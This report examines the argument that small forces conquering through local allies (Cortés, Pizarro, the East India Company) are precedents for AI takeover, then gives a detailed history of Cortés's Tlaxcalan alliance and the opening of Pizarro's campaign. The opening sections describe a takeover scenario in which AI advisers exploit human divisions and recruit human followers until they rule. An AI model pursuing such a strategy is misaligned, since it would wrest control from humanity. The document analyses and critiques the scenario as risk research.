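# Conquest through local allies: Cortés, Pizarro and the East India Company as precedents for AI takeover

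## The argument from the conquistadors to AI

Between 1519 and the early nineteenth century, small European forces gained control of the Aztec Empire in central Mexico, the Inca Empire in the Andes and much of India. In all three places, local people did most of the fighting on the European side. Some writers on AI risk cite these conquests as evidence about AI takeover, in which AI systems take control of the future from humans. They argue that small forces with a modest edge conquered large, divided societies, so an AI with a modest edge might do the same to humanity. This report calls their reasoning the precedent argument.

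### The view that a conqueror must outweigh everyone else

The usual form of the argument comes from *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a post Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) wrote for the research project AI Impacts. He was answering a view he had met in conversation and in print, and he spelled out that view four months later in a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. On that view, a dangerous AI will probably first exist in a laboratory, with very little money and few other resources. To take over the world, it would need more strength than the rest of the world combined, which only a godlike intelligence or godlike technology could supply. Anyone who doubts that an AI will acquire such powers can therefore dismiss the danger.

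On this view, takeover is a single contest between the AI and everybody else. Kokotajlo thought history contained plain counterexamples. In his account, a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world in a short time, even with a minuscule fraction of the world's resources and only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents. It can do this even when it knows little about the place it is invading and quarrels internally. Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico in defiance of his superiors and had to defeat a Spanish army that came to arrest him. Francisco Pizarro's Spaniards fought a civil war during the conquest of Peru.

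Kokotajlo's third case was Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Albuquerque helps the argument because, in Kokotajlo's account, he benefited from neither plague nor civil war, and his enemies also had gunpowder. But he wanted harbours and never tried to rule the empires behind them, so his career is weak evidence about how a small force comes to govern a whole society. The English East India Company, a trading company that became a territorial power, is better evidence on that question. Kokotajlo named it as a relevant comparison in the discussion under a follow-up post.

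The three conquests most relevant to the argument ran as follows. "Small force" here means the Europeans present at the start, excluding the local people who joined them.

| Conquest | Small force | Society it faced | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 Spaniards under Cortés | The Aztec Empire, several million people, with a capital (Tenochtitlan) of more than 200,000 | Landing in 1519; fall of Tenochtitlan in 1521 |
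| Peru, 1532–72 | 168 Spaniards under Pizarro | The Inca Empire, much larger than the Aztec, in the middle of a civil war | Capture of the emperor in 1532; Spanish dominance complete by 1572 |
| India, 1757–1805 and after | Fewer than 1,000 Europeans at the battle of Plassey, beside some 2,000 Indian soldiers in Company pay | Bengal, with tens of millions of people; afterwards Mysore and the Maratha states | Plassey in 1757; the right to collect Bengal's revenue in 1765; wars against Mysore and the Marathas up to 1805 and beyond |

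The figures for Mexico and Peru are Kokotajlo's, and he took them from Wikipedia. They give the right scale, but they can mislead because they compare the number of soldiers on one side with the whole population on the other. He also gives figures for the final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521, when Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The two armies were roughly the same size, and about 99 in every 100 men on Cortés's side came from Mexico. The claim that 500 men conquered an empire of millions is true only of the starting position. An account of the conquest therefore has to cover how Cortés, who started with those 500 men, came to lead about 100,000.

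### How a small force grows

Kokotajlo answered in the talk that military takeover is a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey. The conqueror can do this by winning battles or by offering a better Schelling point than rival claimants do. (A Schelling point is an option people converge on because each expects the others to choose it; a claimant to a throne becomes one when enough people believe that enough others will back him.) He can begin with a weak or isolated rival instead of fighting them all at once. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and some rivals join him after losing to him or without fighting.

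This kind of growth is fast. If each success doubled the coalition, to take an illustrative rate, a force of 500 would pass 250,000 after nine successes. It would never have to defeat an opponent much larger than itself, though an observer who compared only the first and last figures would think the outcome impossible. The old view is still partly right, because the winner needs superior strength in the battles that count, but he can get that strength from the people he is conquering.

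In the written discussion that followed the talk, Kokotajlo tried to quantify how surprising the conquests were. From a list of Spanish assets, he would have guessed that such a force could take on one ten times its size, but the empires it defeated were four orders of magnitude larger. Another participant replied that a multiplier was the wrong kind of model and that conquest might work more like an epidemic. In that model, once the invader's edge is large enough for each success to produce further successes, the extent of the conquest depends mainly on how many people there are to conquer, and hardly at all on the size of the edge. Kokotajlo accepted the correction. On this model, an AI would need an edge above some threshold, rather than one proportional to the size of humanity. A handful of famous successes cannot show where that threshold lies.

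Two participants in the same discussion questioned the mechanism itself. One pointed out that many of the peoples of Mexico were hostile to one another and sought outside help against the strongest power nearby. If that was the main reason they joined Cortés, then his support came more from feuds that existed before he landed than from his victories, and it might have run out once the feuds were settled. The other asked why, if conquest feeds on itself, no empire has ever covered the world. Kokotajlo replied that empires become harder to hold as they grow, because messages take longer, languages multiply, and a ruling group loses cohesion when its enemies become weak and distant. He still thought that conquering a territory is usually a net gain for the conqueror. Whether an AI would share the limits he listed for human empires is a separate question from whether the snowball model is right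 about Mexico.

A local ally, in this argument, is a people, faction or ruler of the region that fights beside the newcomers for its own aims, such as defeating an old enemy. A mercenary, by contrast, fights for pay, and a subject fights because a ruler can punish him if he refuses. Allies can leave or change sides when the newcomers stop serving their aims, and Kokotajlo notes that some Mexican city-states joined Cortés at first and abandoned him later. Allies can also become subjects. Tlaxcala, an independent state east of Tenochtitlan, entered the war as Cortés's ally and came under Spanish rule after it, in breach of the treaties the Spanish had signed. In India, much of the Company's strength lay in sepoys, Indian soldiers whom it paid, drilled and commanded, and who were closer to mercenaries than to allies.

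Newcomers could also govern through a client ruler, a local ruler who depends on them to keep the throne. The Spanish ruled Peru for a time through Manco Inca, until he escaped and raised a rebellion. A client ruler lets a few hundred foreigners give orders through officials whom people were already used to obeying. This is a large part of how so few could govern before they knew the language.

### The argument in four premises

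The numbered argument below is reconstructed from Kokotajlo's post and talk, which did not present it in that form. This version makes the role of disease and luck explicit because his critics pressed him on it.

1. Small forces gained control of societies far larger than themselves.
2. Their edge over those societies was modest.
3. Skill in using local divisions, more than disease or luck, turned that edge into control.
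4. Humanity has divisions of a similar kind, and an AI could have an edge at least as large as the conquerors had.

The conclusion is that an AI could take control of humanity without first being stronger than all of it. Kokotajlo made the more cautious claim that takeover by "a small AI" in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think. He added that one set of historical cases proves nothing about AI, though it may be suggestive.

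Premise 1 is enough to refute the claim that a conqueror *must* begin with more power than everyone else, and a single sound case would suffice. Premises 2 to 4 make the cases informative about AI. If the Spanish advantage was in fact enormous, or if an epidemic was the main cause of Spanish success, the conquests still happened, but they offer little guidance on what a moderately superior AI could do without those conditions.

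Premise 1 depends on what counts as control. A reader of Kokotajlo's *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, the follow-up post of the same year, objected that Cortés and Pizarro had not conquered Mexico and Peru in the sense the word now suggests. They had brought down two young and unpopular empires with the help of local allies, and most of the population stayed beyond effective Spanish control until much later. Kokotajlo replied that conquest should be judged by whether it can still be reversed, rather than by how complete it is. On this definition, a region is conquered at the point of no return, when its people no longer have a realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. The definition suits the comparison with AI, where the practical question is how long people would have to react. It also makes premise 1 harder to check,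 because judging when the local powers lost their last realistic chance is much harder than dating a battle or a treaty.

In the talk, Kokotajlo said he thought the conquerors won because of their technology, but he claimed that it left them far from invulnerable. Spanish handguns took a long time to reload, many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for local cloth armour, and the expedition came close to annihilation several times.

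Premise 3 has the weakest support. Kokotajlo's "non-expert guess" was that strategic and diplomatic cunning combined with technology to produce the result. He based this partly on a thought experiment in which Cortés gave his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and left. Kokotajlo doubted that they would have taken over Mexico, despite their better local knowledge, and inferred that something besides equipment mattered. He attributed the difference to experience, since the Spanish and Portuguese had decades of practice in arriving among strangers and subduing them, while the people they met had no practice in dealing with such arrivals. He also saw that division alone could not explain the conquests, because the conquerors were divided too, yet no Mexican or Andean ruler managed to play one Spanish faction against another and prevail. His explanation, that the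 Spanish were presumably united "in the ways that mattered", does not show why those rulers failed.

As a fallback, he wrote that if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, the conclusion is even stronger, because they won with less. That holds only if nothing else took the place of cunning. If disease or luck did, the conquests owed less to skills an AI could imitate, and the argument is weaker.

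For premise 4, Kokotajlo suggested imagining humans fighting other humans who have AI advisers, rather than humans fighting robots. In this scenario the side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who do not. This need not involve new physical technology. Better software for piloting drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computer systems, analysing intelligence and producing propaganda might be enough. He conceded one difference from the sixteenth century: no AI would have experience of taking over a world. He supposed that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits as experience, but the three conquests do not test this.

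### The state of the evidence, and later uses

Kokotajlo opened his post by saying that he was no historian and had not investigated the cases in detail, and in the follow-up he said that his only reading for it had been several Wikipedia articles. Before reading a 1,400-page edition of William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of the two conquests, he published predictions about what he would find, most of them with probabilities, and afterwards he marked the results. He had given a 65 per cent chance that the Aztecs would prove to have been at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, and he marked that prediction "unclear". He had given a 90 per cent chance that Pizarro modelled his strategy on Cortés's, and he marked that one correct. The criteria were loose and he judged the results himself. A reader also objected that Prescott's work predates much of the documentary evidence now available.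 Kokotajlo later reported that he had read three long histories, and he withdrew a caveat about "chaos & disruption" that he had added to the post in response to critics who stressed disease.

In *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* (2024), the economist James Miller applied the story of Cortés to a world with several rival AIs, any of which might strike early and recruit human collaborators for fear that another would strike first. He credited a series of history podcasts as an influence and wrote the essay with help from the language model GPT-4. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which Miller published in January 2026, includes Cortés, Pizarro, Portugal and the East India Company among its historical analogies for thirteen risks from artificial superintelligence.

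In that later essay, Miller grants that the conquerors' advantages were modest, but the AI he has in mind would have a far larger advantage in foresight over its opponents, so the conquests show the least such a system could do. His argument requires only that the AI's advantage be greater than the conquerors', while Kokotajlo's requires the two to match closely. This makes the historical comparison easier to satisfy, but the argument then depends mostly on a forecast about superintelligence that no study of Mexico, Peru or India can support.

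## Allies with their own war: Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

One objection to Kokotajlo's snowball model was that Mexican states joined Cortés because of feuds that began before he landed, rather than because he kept winning. Many of those feuds came from how the Aztec Empire ruled its subjects and put pressure on its neighbours.

### An empire of tributaries

The Mexica of Tenochtitlan had once paid tribute to the city of Azcapotzalco. In 1428 they took advantage of a civil war over its throne and overthrew it with the help of allies. *Los aliados de Cortés en la conquista de México* (Isabel Bueno Bravo, 2015) describes the empire they then built with Texcoco and Tlacopan as hegemonic rather than territorial. Tributary peoples kept some autonomy, and independent provinces lay between them. Local kings stayed on their thrones as long as they met Aztec demands.

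A 2007 article in *Military History*, available on HistoryNet, explains this arrangement by the limits of transport. Mexico had no draft animals or wheeled vehicles. With one porter for every two soldiers, an army could carry food for eight days, enough to march for three days, fight for one, rest for one and march three days home. At 12 miles a day, it could reach about 36 miles. To go further, it had to collect food from tributaries on the way. A city-state seldom controlled land more than eight miles from its centre, so an army could reach it in one march and defeat it in one battle. A confederation could lose a battle at its border and withdraw into country where the Aztecs had no supplies. The Aztecs weakened such enemies slowly, by taking away their allies and border districts.

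They had been doing this to Tlaxcala for nearly sixty years. By 1519 they had conquered one of its main allies, and another had gone over to them. A third, Huexotzinco, had changed sides in 1512 and returned only in 1517. Tlaxcala could not get salt from the nearby salt lakes, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala*, and no feathers or precious stones came in. The HistoryNet article says Tlaxcala was perhaps two decades from complete defeat, but that is a guess. The Tlaxcalans did tell Cortés they were close to succumbing, though they may have exaggerated to get his help.

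The tributaries had newer grievances. The Mexica chose Moctezuma II as ruler in 1502. He centralised the administration and raised tribute to pay for it, during years of famine and earthquakes. He also dismissed his predecessor's officials and antagonised priests and merchants. The throne did not pass automatically from father to son, so every ruler's death started a contest within the royal family. The tributaries' obedience was least certain during these contests.

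### The road to Tlaxcala

The first people to join Cortés were the Totonacs of Cempoala, near the coast. Bueno Bravo describes how Cortés encouraged them to arrest Moctezuma's tribute collectors and stop paying tribute. He then secretly freed two of the collectors and sent them to Moctezuma with a message of friendship. Moctezuma responded by holding back the force he was preparing in the capital, but a nearby Aztec garrison attacked the Totonacs anyway, and they demanded Cortés's help. In return they offered warriors and told him that the Tlaxcalans would make the best ally against Moctezuma.

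In the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, dated October 1520, Cortés wrote that Moctezuma had recently subdued the Totonacs by force and taken their sons for sacrifice, and that they asked him for protection. He took several of their leading men with him for the "better security" of the Spaniards he left on the coast, so he was holding hostages from his first allies. On the march, subjects of Moctezuma urged him to avoid Tlaxcala. The Totonacs from Cempoala told him this was a trick to keep him from a valuable friendship, and he took their advice and went to Tlaxcala.

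The Spaniards and Tlaxcalans fought for about two weeks before they became allies. In early September 1519 Cortés's horsemen approached a small party of armed men, who fought back and drew the Spaniards towards a much larger force. Cortés wrote that he had offered peace, and he estimated the larger force at four or five thousand. Ross Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, a study of the Tlaxcalan general Xicotencatl, puts it at about 3,000. He suspects that the Tlaxcalan rulers, who were already divided, placed the small party in the road to see whether the Spaniards would attack it.

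Over the following days the Tlaxcalans attacked repeatedly, once at night. By the end about 50 of the 300 Spaniards had died and most of the rest were wounded. According to the HistoryNet article, the porters could have carried ammunition for only seven to twelve hours of hard fighting, and a short encirclement would have ended the expedition. Cortés asked for peace several times without success, and some of his men were close to mutiny.

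### Destroy the Spaniards or adopt them

Four kings governed Tlaxcala jointly, and two of them competed for the lead. Maxixcatl ruled Ocotelolco, the province with the main market. Xicotencatl the Elder ruled Tizatlan, which controlled the army, but he was blind and infirm, and his son Xicotencatl the Younger commanded in the field. In Hassig's reconstruction, neither house could easily support the other's policy, because a victory over the Spaniards would strengthen the young general and a failure would strengthen Maxixcatl. As Tlaxcalan losses grew, the council decided to stop fighting. The general ignored its orders until Maxixcatl's troops and those of Huexotzinco withdrew, which left him too few men to continue.

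Hassig adds a military reason. Armies in central Mexico tried to break the enemy's line and pour through the gap, which was difficult when both sides had the same weapons. The Spaniards could disrupt a line but were too few to exploit the opening. The Tlaxcalans had the numbers, and with the Spaniards beside them they might do to the Aztecs what they had failed to do alone. This is an inference from how they later fought. The HistoryNet article follows Hassig's interpretation closely, so it is not independent support.

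The Tlaxcalans also had to consider what the Spaniards might do if Tlaxcala rejected them. In the same letter, Cortés wrote that six lords came to his camp during the fighting and offered him a yearly tribute from Moctezuma if he would stay away (the passage appears in Fitch's *Moctezuma Sends Gold to the Spaniards*, 2004). Bueno Bravo thinks the Tlaxcalans received Cortés partly because they feared he would reach an agreement with Moctezuma.

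Book 12 of the Florentine Codex gives a very different account. Nahua scholars compiled it in Nahuatl under the friar Bernardino de Sahagún, decades after the war. In Lockhart's translation of *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 10*, the Spaniards destroy the Otomis of Tecoac, a people living on Tlaxcalan land. The Tlaxcalan lords then become "limp with fear", decide to make friends for the sake of the common people, and go out with turkey hens and tortillas. The chapter leaves out the long campaign by Tlaxcala's own army. In Cortés's version, reproduced in Fitch's *Cortes Meets Xicotencatl Tlaxcala Chief* (2004), Xicotencatl arrives with about fifty leading men to ask for pardon and admission to the king's service. Both accounts describe the Tlaxcalans submitting, but the Spanish descriptions of the fighting suggest that the Tlaxcalans had the advantage and chose to stop.

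The Spaniards entered the city of Tlaxcala on 23 September. The rulers gave daughters to Cortés's captains, as Mexican rulers commonly did to seal an alliance, and more than 300 daughters of other nobles went with them.

### Cholula and the first stay in Tenochtitlan

Cortés and the Tlaxcalans first acted together as allies in a massacre at Cholula, a day's march from Tlaxcala. Cholula had been Tlaxcala's ally until a year or two earlier, when it went over to the Aztecs. In October 1519 Cortés entered the city, assembled its nobles in a courtyard and had them killed. By his own count, more than 3,000 people died. He then installed a new ruler. He said that the Cholulans were planning treachery and that their leaders had told him Moctezuma had advised it. The passage is in Fitch's *Moctezuma Asks Spaniards to Stay Put* (2004).

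Hassig rejects this explanation. He finds no evidence of the hidden Aztec army that Spanish accounts mention, and he doubts that one could have reached Cholula in time. The city was also off the road to Tenochtitlan. The Tlaxcalans gained a great deal from the attack. It removed a hostile neighbour, restored the influence of Maxixcatl's family, which had ties there, and committed the Spaniards to the war against the Aztecs. Hassig therefore reads the attack as a test of loyalty that the Tlaxcalans set for the Spaniards.

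The sources disagree on whose idea the visit was. Bueno Bravo reports that Sahagún, the Tlaxcalan historian Diego Muñoz Camargo and the conquistador Andrés de Tapia attributed it to the Tlaxcalans, while Cortés and two later writers attributed it to Moctezuma's envoys. The first group is more persuasive because its members wrote from different sides. Their agreement supports the view that the Tlaxcalans influenced the route, but it does not show that they planned the killing, and Tapia himself believed the ambush was real.

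Cortés reached Tenochtitlan on 8 November. Moctezuma lodged the Spaniards in a palace but made their local allies camp outside the city. The Spaniards, uneasy without their allies, soon seized Moctezuma, and Cortés gave orders through him for several months. In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés asked the Tlaxcalans for 4,000 warriors to fight Narváez's force, but they refused, saying their fight was only with the Aztecs. Cortés won without them, largely by bribing Narváez's men, and added those men to his own force.

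While Cortés was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado attacked Mexica nobles during a religious festival, and the city revolted. The chronicler Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl, a descendant of Texcoco's kings, wrote that the Tlaxcalans had urged Alvarado on because they saw a chance to kill the empire's leading men. Bueno Bravo repeats the charge but acknowledges that Alvarado may have feared an attack. Cortés returned with reinforcements but failed to restore control. Moctezuma died in unclear circumstances, and on the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards and their allies fled.

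### New terms after the defeat

Hassig puts the losses at more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans. In Lockhart's translation of *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 25*, the Mexica clear Tlaxcalan, Cempoalan and Spanish bodies from the same canal. In his *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 26*, the people of Teocalhueyacan, an Otomi community near the capital, receive the survivors gladly. The Mexica did not follow up their victory beyond their own borders. Bueno Bravo thinks they expected the beaten men to find no further support.

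In Tlaxcala the survivors were at their hosts' mercy. For the first time, people charged them gold for food, in the first town they reached. Some rulers considered making peace with the Aztecs and perhaps handing the Spaniards over. Xicotencatl the Younger argued against renewing the alliance with the Spaniards, but lost. The historian Charles Gibson, whom Hassig cites, wrote that the Aztecs had offered to divide their empire with Tlaxcala.

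The Tlaxcalans renewed the alliance on better terms for themselves. They reportedly demanded, among other things, lordship over Huexotzinco, Cholula and Tepeaca. Hassig takes these terms from Muñoz Camargo and from witness testimony that the Tlaxcalans gathered to support their claims on the crown. Both accounts date from decades later and served Tlaxcalan interests, so the exact terms are uncertain. They do fit one of the first joint campaigns, which captured Tepeaca with some 4,000 warriors from Tlaxcala, Huexotzinco and Cholula. Hassig suggests that the Tlaxcalans were again testing whether the Spaniards would keep their word. Bueno Bravo points to another motive, the large revenues that the Aztecs drew from Tepeaca's trade.

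That autumn smallpox killed Maxixcatl and Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac. Tenochtitlan had lost two rulers within months. The next, Cuauhtemoc, tried to keep tributaries loyal by offering them a year's relief from tribute, but many left anyway.

### Winning over the lake cities

Cortés marched back towards the lake at the end of December 1520 and made his base at Texcoco, one of the empire's three leading cities. A quarrel in its royal family gave him an ally there. The king, Coanacoch, was in Tenochtitlan with loyal troops. His rival Ixtlilxochitl (a prince, not the later chronicler) already had his own army before the Spaniards came, and he joined Cortés. Hassig notes that without Spanish support the king's party might have driven Ixtlilxochitl out. Three towns that paid tribute to Texcoco took advantage of its government's absence to change sides, and handed over the Aztec envoys who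 had come to keep them loyal.

Cortés also gained allies after a defeat. Early in 1521 he attacked Iztapalapa with a large allied force, and the defenders broke a dike and almost drowned his army. Soon afterwards the lords of Otumba and four other cities joined him because they wanted protection from Aztec reprisals. In Kokotajlo's model each victory brings allies for the next battle, but in the Valley of Mexico fear of Aztec punishment could bring them after a defeat too. Local feuds won him others. Cities along the lake stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan until the people of Chalco had fought them for some time, and then they joined Cortés with more than 3,000 canoes.

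The coalition could also shrink. On 30 June 1521, during the siege, the Mexica captured 68 Spaniards, and many of the allies went home. Cortés did not punish them, and Hassig considers such comings and goings normal in Mexican warfare. Cuauhtemoc later appealed to the Tlaxcalans as kin, and Bueno Bravo describes them as wavering. Prince Ixtlilxochitl pressed for a tighter blockade instead.

The siege had begun in May, when Cortés's captains cut the aqueduct that supplied drinking water. The attackers then fought along the causeways and on the lake while hunger, thirst and disease weakened the city. It fell on 13 August 1521, after 75 days by Bueno Bravo's count.

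### How many allies there were

The figures below come from modern historians' readings of sixteenth-century accounts, not from censuses, and the kind of people counted sometimes differs from row to row.

| Stage | Spaniards | Local allies | Where the figures appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, April 1519 | 450 soldiers, 100 sailors | None yet | Indigenous Mexico |
| Cempoala, summer 1519 | About 400 | 2,000, or at least 8,000 from a count of captains | Matthew and Oudijk |
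| March inland, August 1519 | 300 foot, 15 horse | 50 to 100 warriors, about 200 porters | Cortés; HistoryNet; Hassig |
| Return to Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | 1,300 | 2,000 Tlaxcalans | Bueno Bravo |
| March to Texcoco, December 1520 | No figure | More than 10,000 | Bueno Bravo |
| Iztapalapa, early 1521 | 200 | 30,000 to 40,000 | Bueno Bravo; Matthew and Oudijk |
| Chalco, April 1521 | No figure | 60,000 | Bueno Bravo |
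| Siege, May to August 1521 | 500 to 900 | At least 24,000; more than 150,000 in Cortés's account | Matthew and Oudijk; Bueno Bravo |

Michel Oudijk and Matthew Restall explain part of the spread in the opening chapter of Matthew and Oudijk's *Indian Conquistadors* (2007). Chroniclers often recorded the number of captains instead of the number of men, and a captain's unit could have 200 or 400 soldiers, so the same record can give totals that differ by a factor of two. Spaniards also often left out their allies. Alvarado mentioned none in his first letter from a later campaign in Guatemala, then noted in parentheses in his second that he had five or six thousand.

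The writers also wanted favors from the king. Spanish conquerors had to report their services to obtain offices and pensions, and Mexican towns sent similar petitions. Xochimilco later claimed to have sent 12,000 men to the siege, although Bueno Bravo lists it among the cities still defending Tenochtitlan when the siege began. Cortés, who put the allied army at 150,000, wrote that with only 900 Spaniards he could not stop the allies from slaughtering the defeated inhabitants, and a larger allied army made that excuse more convincing.

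Hassig cites two chroniclers who reported a Tlaxcalan army of 60,000 marching to the siege. Indigenous Mexico puts Tlaxcala's whole population at about 150,000, so two in every five people, counting women and children, would have had to march. Either the population was much larger, or the 60,000 included many porters and men from elsewhere, or the chroniclers exaggerated.

The proportions are more certain than the totals. Spaniards made up about 2 per cent of the army at the siege by the lowest count, and well under 1 per cent by Cortés's count. The European contribution was larger than the 500 men who first landed, because ships kept bringing soldiers, horses and powder. The HistoryNet article estimates that later arrivals increased the number of Spaniards perhaps eightfold, and that about half survived.

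### What the allies supplied besides warriors

The march inland would have stopped without local food and carriers. Some of the food came from Moctezuma's subjects, who told Cortés that their ruler had instructed them to receive him well. Once Cortés was at war with the Aztecs, he depended on Tlaxcala for supplies and later on Texcoco, which was close enough to supply the siege of Tenochtitlan.

The allies also built and moved Cortés's fleet. Tlaxcalans cut and shaped the timber for twelve or thirteen brigantines (small sailing ships with oars) under the direction of a Spaniard, Martín López. More than 8,000 people carried the parts to Texcoco, and another 2,000 carried provisions. At Texcoco, 8,000 more worked for fifty days to get the ships afloat. During the siege the Mexica reopened gaps in the causeways at night, and 10,000 allied labourers worked to fill them and firm up the ground.

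The allies' information was as valuable as their labour. The Cempoalans chose the route in 1519, and a man from their country guided the column. Lockhart's *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 12* records that when a richly dressed Aztec lord came to meet the Spaniards, they had to ask the Tlaxcalans whether he was Moctezuma. Tlaxcala also gave the Spaniards somewhere to recover after their defeat in June 1520. Without it, the survivors would have had to march to the coast through country where every town had just learned of that defeat.

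### Who used whom

On the older view, Cortés was the strategist and the Mexican states were his instruments. Evidence for this view includes his double message to the Totonacs and Moctezuma, and his success in getting rival allies to defend Chalco together when he could not be there. In Bueno Bravo's account, Cortés also put Maxixcatl's young son on the throne in Tlaxcala after Maxixcatl died, and named Tlaxcalan nobles who favoured him as regents. Hassig treats the boy's succession as ordinary hereditary succession, which makes Cortés's part smaller.

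The newer view reverses the roles. The HistoryNet article calls the conquest a Tlaxcalan victory for which the Spaniards took the credit. Bueno Bravo says that from the native side it was an Indian war for power, like the one that freed the Mexica in 1428. Supporters of this view can point to the Tlaxcalans' decision to spare the Spaniards, the attacks on Cholula and Tepeaca, and the Tlaxcalans' refusal to fight Narváez. Some native rulers also made conquests of their own. In 1584 the lord of Tepexi, seeking exemption from tribute, claimed that his grandfather had accepted a Spanish captain's title and then taken as many as twenty towns to the south before Tenochtitlan fell. About thirty witnesses supported him. Oudijk and Restall, who describe the petition, still caution readers not to forget that Spaniards started the war and benefited most from it.

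The main sources all come from people who had a reason to favour one version of events. When Cortés wrote his second letter, he had defied the governor of Cuba and, four months earlier, lost Tenochtitlan, so he needed the king to see him as the commander of loyal vassals. He described the siege in his third letter, which *Letters of Cortes* (1908) dates to 15 May 1522, when he had a victory to report. Bernal Díaz, a soldier on the expedition, wrote almost sixty years after the events, by Hassig's reckoning. He complained that Francisco López de Gómara had glorified Cortés at the expense of his men, but he meant the Spaniards. Book 12 of the Codex came largely from people of Tlatelolco, Tenochtitlan's twin city, who had good reason to portray the Tlaxcalans as frightened collaborators. The Lienzo de Tlaxcala, a mid-century painted history on cloth, supported Tlaxcala's requests for royal favours.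 Bueno Bravo points out that its painters left out the other native allies and showed the Tlaxcalans accepting Christianity many years too early.

These biases make some episodes better evidence than others. Petitioners gained by exaggerating Tlaxcalan service, and Cortés by exaggerating Tlaxcalan obedience. The story that the Tlaxcalans refused to fight Narváez served neither purpose, and it comes from Díaz, who had no obvious reason to invent it. It shows that they had a limited aim and were free to refuse Cortés. The Tlaxcalans were not a single decision-maker either, since the alliance suited one ruling house more than another. Cempoala was also divided. Its commoners revolted when Cortés destroyed their gods' statues, and their own leaders had to restrain them.

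Cortés became less dependent on the Tlaxcalans during the war. In September 1519 and again in July 1520, Tlaxcala was his only important ally, and he could not have survived its hostility. By May 1521 he had Texcoco as well, the ships were finished, and much of the Tlaxcalan army was camped where he could watch it. He then hanged the Tlaxcalan general Xicotencatl the Younger. The usual explanation is that Xicotencatl deserted or tried to sabotage the campaign, but Hassig finds it odd that a man would march with his army for three days and then slip away without it. He also notes that Cortés punished no other ally for leaving. Cortés, who wrote soonest after the event, mentioned neither a desertion nor the execution.

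Hassig concludes that Cortés removed a possible threat by executing Xicotencatl, and that Chichimecatecuhtli, the rival Tlaxcalan commander who had reported Xicotencatl absent, stood to gain his position. Hassig's evidence is circumstantial, and his own account gives reason to doubt the threat. Xicotencatl had his best chance to break the alliance in the months after Maxixcatl's death, but he took no recorded step against it. Whatever the motive, Cortés could now execute the general of the state that had twice spared him, and its rulers accepted the execution.

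## A civil war and a captured ruler: Pizarro in Peru

Cortés could not have fought the Aztec Empire without local allies, but in November 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the larger Inca Empire with about 168 Spaniards and no local army. Andean allies became important afterwards, when the Spaniards had to take and hold the empire.

### One ruler and many subject peoples

The Inca Empire stretched about 2,400 miles, from the present border of Ecuador and Colombia to south of Santiago, Chile. The anthropologist Terence D'Altroy puts its population at 10 to 12 million in PBS's *Rise of the Inca*, a 2007 interview, while other estimates start at six million. The Incas of Cuzco began to expand soon after 1400, and two rulers, Pachacuti and his son Tupac Inca Yupanqui, made most of the conquests. They first offered gifts and marriages, then made threats, and fought when the threats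 failed.

Like the Aztecs, the Incas kept many local lords in place, but they demanded more of the people under them. Subjects owed two to three months of labour a year. The state moved at least three million people away from their homelands. It sent some to farm good land or guard a dangerous frontier, and it broke up other groups to prevent revolts. The settlers' new neighbours did not welcome them. Some 40,000 kilometres of roads joined about 2,000 way stations and administrative centres, many with large stores of food and clothing. D'Altroy recorded 1,069 storehouses at Hatun Xauxa (modern Jauja) in the central highlands (cited in Perales Munguía 2016, in *Periplos europeos tempranos y fiestas andinas*). The stores along the roads could feed a foreign army as well as an Inca one.

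Historians disagree about how tightly Cuzco controlled all this. Perales Munguía, following the historian Susan Ramírez, thinks the usual picture of a centralised military bureaucracy is exaggerated. In his view, Inca control was limited and flexible, and local groups negotiated their place in the empire at great religious festivals in the state centres. If he is right, the ruler's orders were less certain to take effect in the provinces than the roads and storehouses suggest.

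The empire had no rule that the eldest son should inherit. A dead ruler's sons, and sometimes his brothers, competed for the throne, and the winner's success proved his right to it. D'Altroy thinks this produced able leaders while the empire was growing and factional conflict once it stopped growing. The royal kin groups in Cuzco each kept their own version of Inca history to support their claims.

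Huayna Capac, the last ruler whom all these groups accepted, spent his later years in what is now Ecuador, where he had built a second capital. He died in the 1520s, possibly in an epidemic that had spread ahead of the Spaniards. His son Huascar took the throne in Cuzco. Another son, Atahualpa, stayed in the north with his father's veteran army, and the two went to war. Bravo Guerreira (2003), in *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España*, reports that people largely blamed the outbreak of the war on the intrigues of a chief of the Cañari, a people of southern Ecuador. As he advanced south, Atahualpa took harsh reprisals against the Cañari and against the Chachapoya of north-eastern Peru. By late 1532 his generals had taken Cuzco and captured Huascar. Atahualpa was at Cajamarca, in the northern highlands of Peru, when the Spaniards reached him.

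### The ambush at Cajamarca

Pizarro had sailed from Panama in January 1531 with three ships and 180 men, according to *Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army?* (Pringle 2010). He spent more than a year on the coast, where he received some reinforcements and left a garrison, then marched inland with 62 horsemen and 106 foot soldiers. Almost everything known about the next few days comes from Spaniards who took part.

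Atahualpa could have destroyed Pizarro's column on the mountain road, but he let it approach. According to Kokotajlo, he did so because Pizarro promised that he came in peace and would bring useful information and gifts. Atahualpa also had little reason to be afraid. He had just won a civil war and had tens of thousands of soldiers with him, and an envoy who had visited the Spanish camp reported that the strangers were few and poor fighters. His captors later wrote that he had admitted planning to seize them, breed their horses, and kill or castrate most of the men. They needed to justify striking first, and this story helped them do so, but the plan is still believable for a ruler who thought he had nothing to fear.

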